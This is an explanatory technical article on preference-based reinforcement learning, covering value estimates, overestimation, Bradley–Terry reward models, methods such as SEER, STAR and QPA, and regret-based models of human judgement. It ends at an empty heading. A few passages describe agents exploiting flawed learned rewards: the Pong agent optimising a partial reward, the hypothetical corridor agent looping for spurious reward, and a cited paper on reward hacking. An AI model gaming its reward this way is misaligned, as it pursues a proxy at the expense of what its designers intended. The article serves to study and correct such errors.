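# Using human preferences to correct value estimates in reinforcement learning

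## Rewards, value estimates and pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles of a robot or the picture on a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

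Someone has to specify the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple reward formula based on the robot's sensors will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Even when the reward is correct, it often arrives long after the actions that earned it. The agent therefore relies on a value estimate, a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a state or an action, and this prediction can be badly wrong.

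People can help an agent learn by judging which of two behaviours is better. Most research uses these comparisons to learn the reward. A smaller literature uses them, or the moments when a human supervisor takes over from the agent, to train or correct the value estimate itself. How long a correction lasts depends greatly on whether it changes the reward or the value estimate.

### Return, value and advantage

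The return from a given moment is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With gamma at 0 only the immediate reward counts. With gamma close to 1 the distant future counts almost in full.

Two kinds of value estimate predict this quantity. V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy, so they change when it does. The difference between them is the advantage:

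A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the advantage as the benefit of taking one action and then returning to the policy, relative to following the policy throughout. Since V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's own choices, the advantages in any state average to zero over those choices. An advantage therefore doesn't indicate whether the state itself is good.

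Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "value" has two meanings in this area. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of AI alignment it means a moral or ethical principle. Papers on human feedback do not always distinguish the two.

### Training a critic and improving a policy

The return now equals the reward now plus gamma times the return from the next step. A learner can use this to check one estimate against another without waiting for the episode to end. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it computes the Bellman target:

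y = r + γV(s′), or for action values y = r + γQ(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. If the episode ends with this step, the target is just r. The gap between target and estimate, y − V(s), is the temporal-difference error, and the learner moves its estimate some fraction of the way across the gap. With a neural network this becomes a loss, (y − Q(s,a))², which training reduces while treating y as a fixed number.

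The procedure is efficient, but the target contains the learner's own estimate of the next state's value, and any error in it passes into every estimate that relies on it. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes this worse. Murphy uses an example in which going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, while going left leads to a state with many possible actions, whose random rewards average −0.1. Going left is worse on average, but after a few noisy samples at least one of the many actions tends to have a positive estimate, so a learner that takes the maximum over its estimates will often go left. The result is overestimation, a value estimate higher than the return that follows. A common remedy that needs no human input is to train two value networks and build the target from the lower of their two predictions.

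In an actor-critic method, the critic is the network that estimates value and the actor is the policy. Training repeats a cycle in which the agent acts for a while and records what happens, the critic takes one or more steps towards its Bellman targets, and the actor changes to favour the actions that the critic scores highly. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the actor can shift each action in the direction that increases Q. Murphy recommends that the critic learn faster than the actor so that the value estimates describe the current policy rather than an earlier one.

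Many of these methods use a replay buffer, which stores past transitions so that the critic can train on them repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that this improves data efficiency but reduces stability somewhat. Many also use a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic, to compute the V(s′) or Q(s′,a′) in the target, so that the target does not shift with every update to the critic.

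### A corridor with four steps

Take a corridor of four squares with an exit after the last. In each square the agent can step forward or wait. Stepping out of square 4 carries a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step carries 0. Gamma is 0.9, and the policy is always to step forward. (Murphy works through a three-square version with the same discount.)

We can find the values by starting them all at zero and repeatedly computing the Bellman target for every square at once. After the first sweep, V(4) is 1 and the rest are still 0. The second sweep gives V(3) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the third gives V(2) = 0.81, and the fourth gives V(1) = 0.729. Further sweeps change nothing. In square 3, waiting once and then going on has Q = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while stepping forward has Q = 0.9, so the advantage of waiting is −0.09.

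Suppose a person objects to the step out of square 3, perhaps because the floor there is wet. A designer could change the reward for that step from 0 to −0.2. Or the designer could leave the rewards unchanged and lower the critic's estimate V(3) by the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.7.

| | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Reward changed by −0.2, values settled | 0.567 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 1 |
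| V(3) lowered to 0.7, rewards untouched | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 1 |
| … one sweep later | 0.729 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 1 |
| … two sweeps later | 0.567 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| … three sweeps later | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| V(3) held down by an extra loss term, values settled | 0.648 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 1 |

The changed reward affects the value of every earlier square, with the effect multiplied by 0.9 at each step back. The effect lasts because every later backup includes the new reward in its target. The changed value also affects earlier squares, but only temporarily. The first sweep restores V(3) to 0.9, since neither the reward for the step nor V(4) has changed, and after three sweeps no effect remains. In general, when backups are exact and the values are stored in a table, each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of gamma, so the values converge to the same result wherever they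 started. Neural networks lack this guarantee. They also move towards the target in small steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, V(3) would still be about 0.07 below its target after ten updates.

A temporary change to a value estimate can affect the actor's policy before it is overwritten. Just after the designer lowers V(3), stepping forward from square 2 has an estimated return of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and waiting there has 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An actor that updated at that moment would shift towards waiting, which is not the behaviour the objection to the wet floor was meant to produce. Backups also correct estimates only for states and actions that keep appearing in the data, so an altered estimate can persist for a long time if the agent never takes that action and the replay buffer contains no examples of it.

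To make a value correction last, the designer has to include it in the loss, so that it affects the estimate at every update. Suppose the loss for square 3 is (V(3) − 0.9)² + (V(3) − 0.7)², the usual temporal-difference term plus an equally weighted term for the human's objection. This loss is smallest when V(3) = 0.8. The change affects squares 2 and 1 through their Bellman targets, and the values converge to the last row of the table. If the designer removes the extra term, the values gradually return to the original row.

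Holding the value makes the critic's prediction for square 3 wrong for as long as the extra term remains, because the return from that square is still 0.9. Changing the reward avoids this error, since 0.7 is then a correct prediction of the new return. Whether the error matters depends on how the critic is used. An actor needs the right ranking of actions, while anyone who reads the value as a forecast needs the right amount.

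Reward shaping adds a bonus to the reward to speed up learning. Murphy describes a form in which the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for some function Φ over states. If Φ is −0.2 in square 3 and 0 elsewhere, stepping into square 3 adds −0.18 to the reward and stepping out of it adds 0.2. From square 2, these bonuses cancel after discounting (−0.18 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0), so the return is still 0.81. When the values are stored in a table, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with values equal to Φ. It can change how fast the agent learns, but it doesn't change the best policy. A reward change that is meant to alter the final behaviour must not cancel in this way.

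### From preferences to scores

A preference pair consists of two behaviours, or two actions, and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such records to numerical scores. If item X has score x and item Y has score y, then

P(X preferred to Y) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − y)))

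When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, by 2 to 88%, and by 3 to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In practice only the choices are known, so training looks for scores that would have made the recorded choices likely.

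The designer chooses what the scores represent. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of segments, as video clips one to two seconds long, and scored each segment by summing the rewards that a reward model predicted for its steps. The same formula works with advantages or action values as scores. A supervisor's takeover can also count as a comparison between the action the agent was about to take and the one the human took instead.

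The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 0.2 to the reward of every step in the corridor doesn't change the predicted preferences between segments of equal length. But it does change the returns. An agent that waits in square 4 forever now collects 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while one that leaves collects 1.2, so waiting is better, whereas leaving was better under the original rewards. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish these two reward functions. Christiano and colleagues noted that comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, and normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

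The size of a fitted score is equally hard to interpret as an amount of reward. In square 3, the action values of stepping forward and waiting differ by 0.09, so the formula predicts that people choose "forward" 52% of the time. A supervisor who understood the task might choose it 99 times in 100. To match that, the scores would have to differ by about 4.6, which is more than any return the corridor can produce. The fitted difference measures how reliably people choose one action over the other, which is related to, but not the same as, how much reward is at stake.

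The formula also implies that mistakes vanish as the gap between two items grows, but people still misclick or look away. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap. They recorded a tie as half a preference for each segment and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. Changing preferences are harder to allow for. Lambert notes that they can shift as a person labels many examples, while the standard treatment assumes that each answer is independent of the last.

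### Why people compare instead of scoring

The usual argument against asking people for scores is that they do not use a scale consistently, although a score would seem to carry more information than a comparison and would fix the level that comparisons leave open. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on simulated robot tasks. Later studies support this. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), where people judged computer-generated gestures, agreement between raters was 0.77 for pairwise comparisons and 0.62 for ratings on a scale. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) frequently gave different ratings to behaviours with nearly the same return.

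Comparisons can also be easier to learn from, even without human error. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and trained one reward model on its comparisons and another on the exact reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that exact totals are hard to predict. On Atari games, where the rewards were clipped to a common size, neither method was consistently better.

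The evidence on which kind of feedback takes less effort is mixed. Comparisons were about six seconds faster per page in the gesture study, but participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave about 14 ratings a minute and only 8.7 preferences, and they found comparing more demanding. The gap was widest on a simulated running robot, where the two clips often looked almost identical. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found a plain comparison with an "about equal" option slightly easier than marking a position on a scale, though the scale gave better results.

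So the case for comparisons depends more on their consistency than on their speed, and it is strongest when the items are close in quality. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) therefore recommends finding the plausible contenders with ratings, which can be more efficient for that step, and then ranking them with comparisons, which are far more effective than ratings at ordering close contenders.

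## Training a reward model on comparisons, and how its errors reach the critic

Researchers trained agents on human comparisons for several years before 2017, but only on small problems. Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs of an agent, on control tasks with four degrees of freedom. In other systems, the agent learned only in episodes where a trainer gave feedback. This rules out Atari games, because learning a good policy takes thousands of hours of play. Christiano and colleagues avoided this limit by training a reward model to predict people's judgements of a small sample of clips, and training the agent on the predicted rewards. In their experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

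### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more predicted reward. The second cuts segments out of this behaviour and sends pairs of them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far and passes the new version back to the agent. Because the reward changes during training, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which learn from the policy's latest behaviour and had worked with changing rewards before.

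Later systems also reuse old experience. PEBBLE (Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, 2021) keeps a replay buffer and relabels it by recomputing the reward of every stored transition each time the reward model changes. Otherwise the critic would train on Bellman targets that mix the outputs of several outdated reward models. Most of the later methods in this section build on PEBBLE, so they repeat the same cycle: collecting behaviour, asking for comparisons, fitting the reward model, relabelling the buffer, and updating the critic and the policy.

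The choice of pairs matters because human time is scarce. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

### The loss, and one step of training

For one pair of segments, let Δ be the total predicted reward of segment 1 minus that of segment 2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the person prefers segment 1 with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the recorded answer:

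loss = −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

Here μ is 1 if the person chose segment 1, 0 if they chose segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is P − μ, so the more surprising the answer, the more it changes the rewards.

The corridor with the wet floor in square 3 shows the effect of one update. Suppose segment 1 contains the steps out of squares 1 and 2, segment 2 those out of squares 2 and 3, and the person prefers segment 1. The reward model starts as a table of zeros, so Δ is 0, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the update raises the reward for leaving square 1 to 0.2 and lowers the reward for leaving square 3 to −0.2. The step out of square 2 occurs in both segments, so its contributions cancel and its reward stays at 0. Now Δ is 0.4, P is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51.

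The person objected only to the wet floor, yet the update also rewards the step out of square 1. The comparison gives information about the difference in total reward between the two clips, but not about how to divide that difference among the steps. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this explicit for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression, and the input for each comparison is the feature totals of one trajectory minus those of the other. If a feature has the same total in both trajectories, the comparison gives no information about its weight. This all assumes that people judge clips by summed reward, which later researchers doubted.

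### What the first experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on standard tasks, hiding the true reward from the agent and using it only to score the result. They also taught the agent behaviours for which no reward function existed.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, with large gaps on some |
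| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A running robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Level for much of each episode |

Contractors took three to five seconds on average to make a comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Each result with human labels on the standard tasks comes from a single run, while the results with computer-generated labels are averages over three to five runs.

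Human labels were usually a little less useful than labels from a program that knew the true reward. On Atari, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer program labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, however, contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained on the game's own score by a comparable algorithm. With 1,400 program labels, the robot agents slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward. If so, the learned reward partly predicted future reward, as a value estimate does.

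Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training led to the most informative failure. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent optimised that part.

### From a wrong reward to a wrong value

Nothing in a critic's training distinguishes a learned reward from a true one. In the corridor, suppose the reward model correctly assigns the exit a reward of 1 and keeps the two entries from the update above. With gamma at 0.9, the Bellman targets converge to V(4) = 1, V(3) = 0.7, V(2) = 0.63 and V(1) = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.767. If the objection had changed only the wet step, V(1) would be 0.567. The critic therefore predicts returns under the learned reward exactly, but the reward model's error makes V(1) too high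 by 0.2.

So far the policy would not change. But if the agent could also step back from square 2 to square 1, it could move back and forth between them and collect 0.2 every second step. From square 1, that would be worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.05, which is more than leaving the corridor is worth.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on how large the damage can get. Let ε be the average error of the reward model per step, measured over the states and actions that the current policy produces. Let α be the critic's own average error in predicting the returns that the learned reward implies. Then the critic's average distance from the true value is at most

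ε / (1 − γ) + α

At a gamma of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can become a value error of 1. The derivation sums the reward errors from the current step onward, discounted by gamma. It assumes that the next state has the same distribution as the current one, which is closer to true for a policy in a steady gait than in a short episode. Hu and colleagues offer the derivation as an intuition rather than a tight bound.

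The critic's own errors accumulate in the same way. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) notes that a neural network never matches its Bellman targets exactly. If Q falls short of its target by δ at each step, unrolling the equation shows that Q equals the expected discounted sum of r − δ instead of r. If the reward comes from a model with error e, Q becomes the expected discounted sum of r + e − δ, and the two errors can't be separated by inspecting Q.

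### Why the errors lean upwards

Murphy's example showed that errors do not cancel out when a learner takes the maximum over its estimates. Suppose four actions in a state each have a true value of 5, and the critic's estimates are 5.6, 4.7, 5.1 and 4.6. The estimates average 5, but a learner that takes the highest uses 5.6. With gamma at 0.9 and no immediate reward, the Bellman target for the action leading to this state is 5.04 instead of 4.5.

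The overestimate grows with the number of actions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if m equally good actions have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.82 for ten. They also show that overestimation doesn't require noise in the environment. If the errors average zero across equally good actions but aren't all zero, the maximum exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error.

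Actor-critic methods do not explicitly maximize over action values, but Fujimoto and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the actor's updates also produce overestimation. This can create a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action and the actor takes it more often.

Uniform overestimation would leave the ranking of actions intact, but in practice it differs between states and actions.

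### Measuring it

Researchers measure overestimation by subtracting the observed return from the critic's estimate and averaging the difference over many states, since a single return is too noisy to be useful. Fujimoto and colleagues compared the mean estimate over 10,000 states with the mean discounted return of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer and followed the current policy. DDPG, a standard actor-critic method at the time, clearly overestimated values on both simulated robots they tested.

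On Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues ran the same kind of check on DQN, a deep version of Q-learning that had reached human-level scores on many games. Its value estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the estimates rose sharply. In Pong, the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

### Remedies without human input

Double Q-learning trains two value estimates on different experience. It uses one to choose the next action and the other to value that action, whereas the maximum uses a single estimate for both. In the example above, a second critic with independent errors might give the chosen action a value of 4.9, for a target of 4.41. That target is slightly low, but such errors average out over many cases. Double DQN, the adaptation by van Hasselt and colleagues, uses DQN's existing target network as the second estimate. It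 raised the median score on the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level.

But the target network is only an older copy of the critic, so the two share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two value functions that supply each other's targets, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Using an entirely separate network for each function reduced overestimation much further, often causing underestimation, but the overall gain in score over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%. Giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed performance. A smaller gap between estimate and return is therefore weak evidence of a better policy.

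In actor-critic methods the policy changes slowly, which makes the current critic and its older copy even more alike. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Double DQN approach hardly helped with these methods. Their algorithm, TD3, instead uses the lower of two critics' predictions in every target. This can cause underestimation, which they consider a much smaller problem than overestimation, because the actor avoids actions whose values are underestimated and so does not spread the error. Taking the minimum also favours states where the two critics agree.

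A different problem arises when the buffer contains no example of an action. The Bellman target uses the value of the policy's next action, and if that action is untried, the critic can only extrapolate its value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error and addresses it by keeping the policy close to the actions in the data. An agent that is still exploring will eventually try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent trains on a fixed dataset and never gets that correction.

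Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic's loss instead of the policy. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty that pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the Bellman error anchors the actions that appear in the data, so the penalty falls mostly on the others. Take a state where the data contain one action, with a Bellman target of 1, while the policy prefers an untried one. In simplified form the loss is

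(Q(seen) − 1)² + 0.2 × (Q(untried) − Q(seen))

The untried action has no data to counteract the penalty, so its value falls with every update. The seen action's value settles at 1.1, then returns to 1 once the policy switches to that action and the two penalty terms cancel. The temporary rise to 1.1 shows why this version guarantees a lower bound only on the policy's expected value, not on each action's value.

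None of these methods can detect a wrong reward. Two critics trained on the same reward model learn the same mistakes, and the lower of their predictions is still too high if the reward model gives the behaviour too much reward. CQL ties its estimates to the learned reward of every transition in the data, even when that reward is wrong.

### Treating both errors at once: SEER and STAR

Most preference-based systems run a standard algorithm such as TD3 on top of the reward model and rely on it to control overestimation. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not enough when labels are scarce, because the reward model overfits and the critic is then trained on its incorrect rewards. Their method, SEER, changes both the reward model and the critic.

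SEER trains the reward model with label smoothing, which replaces the label (1, 0) with (1 − λ, λ) for some small λ. With an ordinary label, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap Δ grows, so training on the corridor comparison would push the rewards for squares 1 and 3 apart without limit. Smoothing gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap, log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1 and 4.6 for λ = 0.01. In the corridor, a λ of 0.1 would stop the two rewards at 1.1 and −1.1. Christiano and colleagues' assumption of a 10% chance of a random answer limits the influence of a mistaken label, but under it the loss still falls as the gap widens.

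To restrain the critic, SEER computes a second, conservative value estimate from the replay memory. For tasks with a short list of possible actions, it arranges the memory as a graph, with states as nodes and recorded transitions as links. The program then repeats Bellman backups over the graph, taking the maximum only over actions that the agent has tried in each state. For continuous actions a network learns the estimate, with a soft maximum over stored actions in place of the exact one. The conservative values define a reference policy that favours the actions they rate highly, and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, draws the agent's policy towards it. (The formulas for continuous actions add this penalty to an objective that the agent maximises, which would push the policy away. The accompanying text makes clear that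 the aim is to reduce the divergence.)

Bai and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions, the conservative estimate never exceeds the ordinary optimal value, and equals it once the agent has tried everything. But both quantities use the same learned reward. The memory records the transitions that happened, but people have never judged what most of them were worth. If the reward model overrates a familiar action, the conservative estimate will overrate it too.

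*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, is a revised version of SEER. Its "preference margin regularisation" has the same formula as SEER's label smoothing, and its policy regularisation again uses a conservative estimate from the replay memory. *STAR* adds a derivation of the finite gap and more thorough measurements.

The online tests cover three simulated walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Cheetah Run, Button Press and Window Open each used 100 comparisons, Walker Walk used 200, Quadruped Walk 1,000 and Sweep Into 4,000. A program labeled the comparisons using the true reward. Scores are relative to SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that trained on the true reward. STAR averaged 0.94, compared with 0.53 for PEBBLE and 0.70 for MRN, a method that tunes the reward model according to the critic's performance.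 Because the program never mislabels a pair, the benefit of smoothing here must come from less overfitting, and the tests don't show how well smoothing works when people make labeling errors.

Removing each part in turn gives a sense of what it contributes:

| Version | Cheetah Run (return) | Window Open (success, %) | Sweep Into (success, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 713.5 | 65.0 | 81.2 |
| Without the preference margin | 609.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
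| Without policy regularisation | 579.7 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0 | 41.6 |

Policy regularisation matters somewhat more on all three tasks. For the margin, even a smoothing of 0.01 helped, but too much hurt. Tasks with more comparisons needed less smoothing, as would be expected if smoothing compensates for a shortage of labels.

STAR's offline tests, which used real human preferences, show a smaller gain than the paper's headline improvement of 29.7%. On the D4RL benchmark, STAR averaged 58.7 on maze tasks and 91.5 on locomotion, about 4% better than DTR, the strongest rival in the comparison, which averaged 55.9 and 88.7. On a set of robot-arm tasks, a method that learns action values directly from preferences scored slightly higher than STAR, at 79.3 to 77.0. STAR's offline scores are identical to SEER's, down to the standard deviations, so the two papers provide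 only one set of offline evidence.

Bai and colleagues had shown SEER's reduction in overestimation only as a curve, but for STAR they give numbers, all from Cheetah Run. SURF, an earlier method that adds labels generated by the reward model itself, overestimated by 32%, MRN by 25% and STAR by 7%. The measurement follows Fujimoto and colleagues in comparing the critic's estimates over 10,000 states with the current policy's return, but the critic predicts learned rewards while the return uses true ones. The gap therefore includes the reward model's error as well as the critic's. It also depends on the scale of the learned rewards, which preferences do not determine. Smoothing makes these rewards smaller, which lowers the critic's estimates even if the critic is no more accurate, so it could account for some of the fall from 25% to 7%. The improvement in returns does not have this weakness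 because it is measured with the true reward.

In a further demonstration, people taught simulated robots four new skills, including a backflip and a high jump, with 50 comparisons each. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for their backflip, though with a different learning algorithm and no pre-training.

### Comparisons spent on the wrong behaviour

Smoothing and conservative estimates help an agent use the labels it has, but it also matters which behaviour people label. Many systems select the pairs expected to most improve the reward model as a whole, usually those on which several reward models disagree. Researchers had noticed that this often works little better than choosing pairs at random. Hu and colleagues attribute this to "query-policy misalignment": the pairs often show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, so the labels improve the reward model in states the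 agent doesn't visit.

Hu and colleagues show that the segments chosen for comparison can be unlike the agent's current behaviour. They first demonstrate this on a small navigation task, in which an agent must cross a square from one corner to the other, moving at most one unit in each direction per step. The agent learns from only eight comparisons of five-step segments. With PEBBLE as the learning system, both random selection and selection by disagreement mostly picked segments away from the agent's current path. The agent learned clearly faster when the segments came from its recent behaviour. On three larger locomotion tasks, Hu and colleagues calculated that the current policy was unlikely to produce the segments PEBBLE had chosen for comparison.

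The proposed remedy, QPA, draws pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the critic's training data from these trajectories, and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter pairs to get more training data from each label. The error bound above explains the focus on recent data. In that bound, ε measures reward errors only where the current policy goes, so comparisons from elsewhere do not reduce it. α measures the critic's errors in the same places, which is why QPA trains the critic more on recent data.

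With 100 comparisons on Walker Walk, QPA reached a return of 803, compared with 611 for SURF and 389 for PEBBLE. SAC trained on the true reward reached 949. On Humanoid Stand, QPA reached 467 and PEBBLE 385 with 10,000 comparisons, but all the methods stayed below 80 with 5,000. The robot-arm results are much less certain. On Drawer Open, for example, QPA succeeded 65% of the time and PEBBLE 58%, with standard deviations above 40 points over five runs. A program again supplied all the labels.

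Reserving 20% or 50% of the comparisons for older behaviour made QPA worse, which supports the diagnosis. The Pong failure is also consistent with it, because comparisons collected at the start of training soon stop reflecting the current policy. Methods that learn only from fresh behaviour, like those of Christiano and colleagues, largely avoid the problem when they collect comparisons throughout training, but they need far more interaction with the environment.

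Concentrating on the present policy leaves the reward model with little correction on actions that the policy does not yet take often. The actor improves by moving towards those actions, but the bound only concerns how accurately the critic evaluates the present policy. Relabelling creates a similar problem because it uses a reward model fitted to recent behaviour to label old transitions.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues study the choice of pairs theoretically. Their algorithm repeatedly draws a random reward function that is plausible given the answers so far, trains a policy on it, and compares a run of this policy with a run of the previous one. The random draws keep the agent exploring. A second version collects runs in batches and asks only about the pairs whose feature differences add most to what earlier comparisons have covered. It performed about as well with far fewer questions.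 The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer with exactly the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model.

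## Whether a comparison reflects reward, advantage or value

The reward models in the previous section depend on the assumption that a person comparing two clips adds up the reward in each and tends to choose the clip with the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return, since it covers only part of an episode. They argue that people also consider where a clip starts and where it ends. If so, a network trained on comparisons learns something closer to an advantage or a value than to a reward, and an agent that treats the network's output as a reward may behave differently.

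The computer-labelled tests of STAR and QPA could not have exposed this problem, because the program that produced the labels followed that assumption. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that labels based on the summed reward of short segments don't match human judgements, so its simulated human compares whole trajectories instead.

### Two clips that earn nothing

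In the corridor, only the step out of square 4 gives a reward. Suppose a person compares two clips of two steps each, both starting in square 2. In clip A, the agent steps forward twice and ends in square 4. In clip B, it waits twice. Both clips have a partial return of 0, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose each half the time, but most people would presumably choose A.

The regret model of Knox and colleagues scores a clip by how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour. For one step,

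regret = V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) = −A\*(s,a)

where the star marks the values of the optimal policy. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and people tend to choose the clip with less of it. In the corridor the optimal policy always steps forward, so the values from the opening section apply. Clip A has no regret. Each wait in square 2 has an advantage of −0.081, which gives clip B a regret of 0.081 + 0.9 × 0.081 = 0.154.

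Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third score, the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the person's own estimate of the value of the clip's final state. *SP3O*, a method from August 2026, uses a similar score that adds the rewards of every step but the last to a noisy estimate of the last action's Q-value under the policy the person is watching. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that people judge an unfinished clip by imagining how it continues, and that a pessimistic continuation can reverse their choice.

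The table gives each score with discounting (Marklund and Van Roy leave the discount out), and adds two clips with different starting squares.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: forward twice, from square 2 to square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B: waits twice in square 2 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.656 |
| C: forward twice, from square 1 to square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| D: waits twice in square 4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

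Regret and bootstrapped return both rank A above B by the same margin, because the two clips start in the same square and nothing in the corridor is random. Regret ranks C, where the agent makes no mistakes, above D, but bootstrapped return ranks D higher because the agent ends next to the exit, despite wasting two steps. The SP3O score matches the bootstrapped return if the person expects the agent to step forward from then on. If the person expects the agent to always stop in square 4, every clip has an SP3O score of 0.

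The models differ further when outcomes are random. Buying a winning lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a losing one, because Q\* averages over the possible results. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore distinguish regret from the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus the optimal value of the final state minus that of the first. The change in expected return includes the effect of luck, and it equals negative regret when nothing is random.

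### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

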